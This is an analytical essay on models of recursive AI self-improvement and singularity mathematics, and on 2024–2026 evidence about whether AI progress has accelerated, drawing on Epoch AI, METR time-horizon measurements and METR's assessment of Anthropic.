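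Solomonoff expected the hardware for ten thousand machines with human computing power to cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would put the singularity at around 2036. He took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they would fail before then, but still thought the research community would grow at least 100-fold. He thought the forecast depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. Earlier falls had required radically new technologies, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would come.

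The four-year version of the loop assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which isn't true of chips. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of transistor counts took about a sixth more research than the one before. But the researchers in Solomonoff's loop become twice as fast with each doubling, so successive doublings would take 2 years, 1.17 years, 0.68 years and so on. Infinitely many would fit into just under five years, so harder ideas alone would hardly slow the loop. Building chip factories and testing new designs probably would slow it, because faster thinking does little to shorten either.

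### The economic model

Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the most thorough study of these models, gives it as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) scales how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but makes progress only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces a lower percentage growth rate as A rises.

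With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of technology therefore falls toward zero. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that percentage. Technology then grows exponentially, but its growth rate does not keep rising.

AI changes this because better AI can directly increase the supply of researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research as well as people would, and let A measure their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computation. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is then L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

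dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, meaning λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides percentage growth by 2^β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the last. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer.

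The result holds only when AI does essentially all the research. If some tasks still need people, those tasks become the bottleneck, and doubling the number of AI researchers increases output by less. The model also describes workers who become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

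### Estimates of the returns to AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether λ exceeds β. It uses the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when the exponent r is above 1. (The paper calls this ratio r, but here r means the exponent.) The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of the ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. The 90 percent intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one of the three excludes a ratio below 1, so the data support acceleration but do not establish it.

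Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent r is 1.39. Chan and colleagues use these values to illustrate how quickly research could speed up after full automation. They start from a recent estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

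The estimate of λ in this calculation is suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed in his model that crowding keeps λ at or below 1. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought to his essay that the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists communicate through slow speech. That might make λ higher for machines, but it doesn't explain this estimate, because Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who wrote papers.

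A more likely explanation is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so the estimated contribution of researchers includes progress that came from more computing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the ratio λ/β upward. The effect on the illustration depends on how one corrects the bias. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping λ/β unchanged gives r = 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 gives r = 0.99, and progress doesn't accelerate.

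Other simplifications could make the estimates too low. Most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as further training and better software tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equal to several ordinary ones, although it's possible that no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. The equation comes from economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it at the growth rates in the illustration.

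Research also requires experiments, which use computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but others may appear only at full size.

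Automation could also speed up research without any feedback. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, if AI that capable needs no more computing power than today's. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Such an increase would raise the pace of research once. The pace would keep rising only if λ exceeded β.

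### Acceleration without a singularity

In all the models that use a power of A, every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord points out that this follows from the formula. He considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. Growth is hyperexponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, grows without limit as A rises.

Reaching a singularity takes more than that. Because A grows at the rate f(A), it needs a time of dA/f(A) to rise by a small amount dA. The time it needs to rise from its starting value A₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

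t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that time. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date. For f(A) = A², the integral equals 1/A₀, so there is a singularity. For f(A) = A, the integral up to any level grows without bound with the logarithm of that level, so there is no singularity.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is hyperexponential. But the integral grows as log log A, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. A therefore grows double exponentially, and each squaring of A takes the same time. Going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million.

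Infinitely many growth equations give faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity at a finite date. Multiplying the rate A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, and multiplying by another nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had found a nearly identical sequence by adding one logarithm at a time. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity at a finite date.

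Ord suggests one way that progress in AI research could be proportional to A log A, where A is the number of researchers. If researchers learn a little from one another, each one's productivity could grow in proportion to log A. This is essentially Kurzweil's network argument. Ord concedes that crowding or harder ideas could easily change this result. Multiplying A log A by A^(−0.05), which represents a very mild form of either effect, makes the growth rate rise until A reaches about 485 million and then fall forever.

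That example also illustrates why observers could not predict a singularity from measured growth alone. Whether the integral is finite depends on f at every level of A, including levels that no one has reached. Growth could accelerate over a 100-million-fold increase in A and then fade, or it could start slowly and explode later. Ord concludes that measurements of increasing returns are only limited evidence for an explosion.

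Growth can be hyperexponential without being hyperbolic, which would mean becoming infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example, a measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months and the percentages are continuous rates. A rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and remains finite at every later date. Someone using the standard economic model would wrongly conclude that this growth must be hyperbolic. If it were, a growth rate that doubled from 10 to 20 percent in one month would become infinite the month after.

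Whether growth is hyperexponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if A goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. Ord compares this to an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test but could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

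### The time around the loop

In equations like dA/dt = f(A), every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and argues that it matters more for a singularity than the size of each improvement.

With a fixed generation time, no singularity is possible. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive in yearly steps, each adding A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A year later A is about 10 trillion. This growth is double exponential, but A remains finite at any given date because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps fit before then. The same is true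 if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips around the loop in a finite time. Ord's theorem states two conditions that are necessary and together sufficient:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps.
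- The improvements must add up to infinity. They don't have to get larger, and can even shrink, as long as their sum has no limit.

Solomonoff's simplified loop meets both conditions, since the generation times of 2, 1, ½ and so on add up to 4 years and each trip doubles computing speed. A loop whose first trip takes six months and whose later trips each take 10 percent less time than the one before would also meet them, because those times add up to 60 months. But trips that keep getting shorter don't always add up to a finite time. If the machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first, the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on times as long as the first trip, and their sum grows without limit. If the machines are n² times as fast, the sum is about 1.6 times the length of the first trip, and a singularity is possible.

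If generation times shrink too slowly, even very large improvements cannot produce a singularity. Ord compares a loop whose nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A with one whose nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. However, starting from A = 1, the first loop produces a 620-digit number in just over two years, while the second barely triples A in that time and needs about a century to reach infinity. Knowing whether a model has a singularity therefore helps very little in predicting how fast things would change over the next few years.

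Doubling times can mislead here because they depend on both how long each trip around the loop takes (the generation time) and how much A grows per trip. If a three-month loop doubles A on one trip and quadruples it on the next, the doubling time halves but the generation time stays the same. A doubling time that shrinks toward zero is enough for hyperexponential growth, but a singularity is possible only if the generation time also shrinks toward zero.

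The generation time is also a problem for Chan and colleagues' 17-month illustration. Its third doubling takes 2.6 months and its ninth about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would need to improve models substantially between training runs, make each run much more productive, or shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues list these runs among the frictions that could slow an explosion, and note that nobody knows how far developers can work around them.

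### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The minimum time varies widely between loops. Replacing the most advanced method of making chips takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same.

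If generation times reach a minimum and each trip still improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so generation times shrink and growth is hyperexponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster, machine-speed rate.
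4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off as in an S-curve.

Suppose each trip doubles A in the loop that starts at six months and shortens by 10 percent per trip, and that no trip can take less than a month. The loop reaches this minimum after 17 trips, or 50 months, when A has risen about 130,000-fold. A then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, whereas without the minimum infinitely many more doublings would fit into the next ten months. In this case, the minimum prevents a singularity but does very little to make growth manageable.

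The four phases depend on percentage gains staying constant. Growth at the minimum generation time would be linear if each trip added only a fixed amount to A, and would stay hyperexponential if the percentage gains kept rising. Growth could also reach the ceiling before generation times reach their minimum, and then the machine-speed exponential would never appear.

Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main training of models and for later training by trial and error. This is sensible because companies can measure a generation time more easily than general intelligence. He also warns that research could become dangerously fast even if it did not keep accelerating. If AI made research permanently ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

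### Random breakthroughs and late detection

The models so far give a definite date for a singularity, but breakthroughs arrive unpredictably. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth growth in Chan and colleagues' model with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor, and the expected rate of improvements rises with A. The randomness affects when the singularity happens, but whether it happens still depends on whether λ exceeds β.

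Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. Their test gives the observer unrealistic advantages, including a complete record of improvements, the exact starting rate, and the exact amount of acceleration to look for. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The table gives times in months and uses the same λ and β as the 17-month illustration. With perfectly smooth growth, the singularity would come after 16.65 months.

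| Effect of each improvement on A | Average date of singularity | 90% range | Improvements needed for detection | Average date of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Up 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubles | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Up tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the date is fairly predictable and the observer detects acceleration with most of the time remaining. A few large improvements make the date very uncertain and delay detection. With improvements that double A, the observer typically recognizes the acceleration after 17 months, when progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. Real observers would do worse than this ideal one because they see papers and product releases and would not know the starting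 rate exactly.

Waiting for a more precise forecast would not help much, because even with every parameter known, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays a constant fraction of that time. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time rather than a calendar date. With improvements that double A, a response that takes a year to prepare has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time only if work starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a one-year response started on the first day would have less than a 95 percent chance of being ready in time.

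Uncertainty about λ/β affects the date of a singularity more than random timing does. Li and colleagues turned one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution. The ratio had a 74 percent chance of being above 1. In those cases, the median wait for a singularity was about 17 months, but there was a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because a ratio only slightly above 1 puts the singularity extremely far away. Any single estimate of the wait, including the 17-month median, is therefore a poor summary.

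These results illustrate the mathematics, and Li and colleagues say that they are not forecasts. Nobody knows how large a typical improvement in AI is, or even what should count as one improvement. The table is also based on the assumption that each improvement helps research as soon as it arrives.

When Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research, the singularity disappeared, however short the delay. This agrees with Ord's result for fixed generation times. Growth was still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, A is eventually squared about every 6.4 months.

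Developers could also weaken the loop by assigning some AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. To turn the hyperbola into an exponential, the share has to rise with capability, to 47 percent when A is ten times its starting level and 85 percent when it is a thousand times. Even then, safety research may not keep up. Li and colleagues give an example in which the diverted share approaches 100 percent, but safety problems get harder so quickly that safety still falls further behind capability.

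## Whether AI progress has sped up since 2022

In the models of recursive self-improvement, growth accelerates because AI speeds up AI research. Researchers have begun to measure whether that is happening, and they have found signs of two speed-ups. In late 2024, AI models started improving two to three times as fast as before on tests of programming and mathematics. That was too early for automated research to be the main cause. In 2026, progress at the AI company Anthropic sped up again, and AI probably contributed. The evidence for the 2026 speed-up is much weaker, partly because Anthropic has kept most of it private.

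### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April, compared eight growth curves on four measures of what AI models can do:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score.
- The time horizon, measured by the nonprofit METR, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm.
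- An index of mathematics combines several sets of problems, from competition questions to very hard ones written for AI.
- The last index comes from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

Percentage scores on a single test are a poor guide to the pace of progress, because they level off near 100 however fast the models improve. For the index of mathematics, Epoch AI therefore assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

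1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The formula puts easy and hard tests on one scale, which Epoch AI rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

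The curves range from steady progress to a finite-time singularity. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are parameters fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Two lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Line with an optional break | Straight, or two pieces | Steady, or one change of pace |
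| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

The analysis uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon itself grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows double exponentially.

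Epoch AI scored curves on how well they predicted later data, whereas Nagy and colleagues, in their work on computing hardware, scored them on how well they fitted data already in hand. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the first few models, recorded the errors in predicting the later ones, added one more model to the fit, and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the next six months. A curve that bends to follow chance variation does badly on this test because the bend makes its forecasts less accurate. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways, one of which keeps frequent releases from looking like fast progress, and dropped data points to see which rankings depended on a few models.

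Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Across those three, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and another for models that answer directly. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

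The pair of lines had the advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI divided the models in 2026, when the success of reasoning models was already well known, whereas any break in the line with an optional break was estimated from the data alone. Still, the division follows a real change in how developers build models, so it is more defensible than a break chosen by eye. Within a few months, developers let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems by trial and error. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

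A single line fitted the WeirdML results best, which suggests no speed-up. This may be because developers didn't train their models for a test with so few attempts and no tools. The data may also be too limited to show a speed-up, since they include only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. So the study is good evidence of faster progress on such problems, but weak evidence about anything else.

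### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas an upward-bending curve implies that progress will keep getting faster. The record of computing hardware could similarly show either a break around 1944 or a smooth upward bend.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the pace changed once or is still rising. Suppose an index rises by 6 points in 2023 and by 14 in 2025. If the pace changed once, the index gains another 42 points over the next three years. If the pace keeps rising by 4 points every year, it gains 66, and if the pace keeps rising by the same percentage, it gains 104. In Epoch AI's study, several curves that keep accelerating predicted individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines did, so April's data could not show which pattern was correct.

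In September 2026 Epoch AI refitted the two lines to newer scores on its main index. The best score to date had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the new line was already almost 5 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

In the two years after the break, all 13 record-setting reasoning models scored within about 2 points of a straight line. The scores dipped slightly below the line around the end of 2025 and finished slightly above it, which hints at an upward bend, but the gaps were no bigger than the uncertainty in the scores. Up to that summer, then, the index was better evidence for a single change of pace than for continuing acceleration.

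One reason to be careful with the claim that progress more than doubled its pace is that the slower figure, 6 points a year, depends on where the old line starts. That line begins with GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023. The next model to beat it came almost a year later and scored less than half a point more. Two versions of the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 113 and 118. If the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022 performed about as well, the index rose by 8 to 13 points in the year before the old line begins, and the faster figure of 14 points a year looks less exceptional. The April study included an early GPT-3.5 result and still found acceleration, so the starting point does not explain the whole difference.

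The latest scores in the September data show no further speed-up. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and by the end of August the record was almost 3 points below the line. Extending the line to mid-November 2026 gives about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174, so even a record several points above the line would be only weak evidence of another speed-up.

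### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has the advantage of a natural unit, the time a task takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

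A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code.

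In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. METR estimated the doubling time of the horizon over three periods, all ending with the newest models:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
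| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For models from before 2023, METR kept the old estimates in both columns.)

The doubling time shortens down each column, as it would under hyperexponential growth. A single speed-up in 2024 would also produce this ordering, because the periods overlap and a later starting date leaves out more of the slow early years. In its original work, on models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Epoch AI later found that the horizon had begun to grow faster, and preferred to fit two exponentials, one for each kind of model.

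The choice of tasks affects these numbers considerably. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11 percent, to 320 minutes. Claude's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 89 times as long on the new ones, although neither model had changed. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers them an improvement, but it had no strict rule for choosing them, and another reasonable choice would have given a different doubling time.

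The bigger problem is a shortage of hard tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other times are estimates. If a model completes nearly everything in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, and the result depends on a few tasks. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or almost eleven months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought that forecast was much too low. In May, METR warned that measurements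 above 16 hours were unreliable.

Unfortunately, the test loses precision at the task lengths where some people expect the horizon to start growing faster. Todd gives the usual argument in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post from spring 2026. A model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also be able to manage one of several months. A commenter replied that people don't work that way, since a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature alone still can't direct a project with a million lines of code. The reply seems to me stronger for tasks that need experience and judgment than for long runs of routine work, where most of the difficulty is reliability.

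*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's caution about applying trends from programming and mathematics to other work.

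### How the scale changes the curve

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the units. In Ord's chess example, linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that gains 40 points a year improves its odds tenfold every decade.

Epoch AI's index of mathematics works the same way. By the formula above, the odds of a correct answer are e^(a(θ − b)), so each equal addition to ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. When the index rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. Percentage differences in the index are meaningless because Epoch AI chose the values 130 and 150 for convenience. A model that scores 165 is not 10 percent more able than one that scores 150.

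The time horizon can turn a straight line into a hyperbola. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake, and that this chance rises by one percentage point a month:

| Month | Chance of getting through an hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

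The horizon doubles in five months, doubles again in about two and a half more, and becomes infinite in the tenth month, when the model merely stops making fatal mistakes on tasks of this kind. Real tasks are less uniform, but the example shows why Ord doesn't equate an infinite time horizon with infinite intelligence.

If one model is better than another on one sensible scale, it is better on all of them. A finite-time singularity also remains under a change between measures that Ord calls "similar", meaning that whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. Elo points and odds are similar in this sense, but the time horizon and the success rate are not. Hyperexponential growth depends more on the choice of scale. Ord notes that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

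A sudden change of pace also remains visible after a smooth change of scale. If B = h(A), where h is smooth, then B changes at the rate h′(A) × dA/dt. A is at the same level just before and just after a break, so h′(A) cancels out of the ratio between the two rates. On Epoch AI's main index, the best non-reasoning model scored 137.6, and the first record-setting reasoning model scored 136.6. At about that level, reasoning models were improving more than twice as fast as the others, and no smooth change of scale would alter that ratio by much. It could alter a comparison between the pace in 2023 and the pace in late 2026, however, because that compares gains on easy problems with gains on hard ones.

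### How much AI helps researchers

Companies have also asked their researchers how much AI contributes to the work, since faster progress alone doesn't show what caused it. Todd describes an internal survey of 18 researchers at Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. One thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody thought this was possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if the researchers discussed their answers further.

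Other surveys cover how much people think AI raises their productivity. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers estimated a median gain of 2-fold with Opus 4.6 in February and an average gain of 4-fold with Mythos. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The same people estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, so automated research can't explain much of the change in late 2024. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that the true gain at Anthropic in the spring was about 1.6-fold.

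When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than their productivity does, because progress also depends on computing power. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold increase in productivity makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a 4-fold increase would less than double the pace. Both estimates are consistent with the pace of progress rising with roughly the 0.4 power of productivity, in which case doubling the pace would take an almost sixfold increase.

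### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from an outside investigation by METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Since most of that period falls after the arrival of reasoning models, the doubling would come on top of the earlier speed-up.

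Several details weaken the claim that progress is now "twice as fast". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Finally, "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year at a higher level of an index, and that comparison depends on the index's scale.

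METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. By the rule above, that requires researchers to be more than four times as productive, which is close to what Anthropic's staff had said about Mythos and well above what Todd and Greenblatt believed. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, AI assistance alone would have raised it 1.3-fold, and a doubling of productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be enough. The lower estimate therefore fits the other evidence better, though AI tools improved between the spring and the autumn and the productivity gain may well have grown.

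Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR states that the removed material included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

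Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August the company reported publicly that it had not reached a factor of 2. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment or see the hidden parts, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already met it. The uncertainty range is as wide as 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters more for the company's obligations than as a measure of the pace of research.

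### Bigger budgets, new methods and catching up

Other explanations don't involve a feedback loop. The most obvious is spending, since training budgets have grown much faster than hardware has improved. But steadily rising budgets would produce only steady progress. To explain a speed-up, they would have to rise faster than before, at least for a while. Todd suspected that this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and so may have been about five times as large. An unusually big training run brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't do one every few months. METR looked at Anthropic's training figures and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the recent acceleration. That is strong evidence against the spending explanation at Anthropic, although readers have to take the figures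 on trust.

New training methods are the most likely cause of the change in late 2024, and the speed-up from them could also be temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of the computing power in a training run, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total cost. After that, reinforcement learning makes up half of the total and can't grow much faster than the budget. Progress would be rapid during the increase and slower afterwards. There was no sign of such a slowdown up to summer 2026, as progress held steady at 14 points a year, but developers may not have finished scaling up reinforcement learning.

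Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. On the company's own index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, which allows comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models, the score was close to the existing trend. A company that starts behind can improve faster than its competitors without speeding up progress at the frontier. This would also explain why METR's estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when other companies are included.

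Revenue growth can be misread in the same way. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's does.

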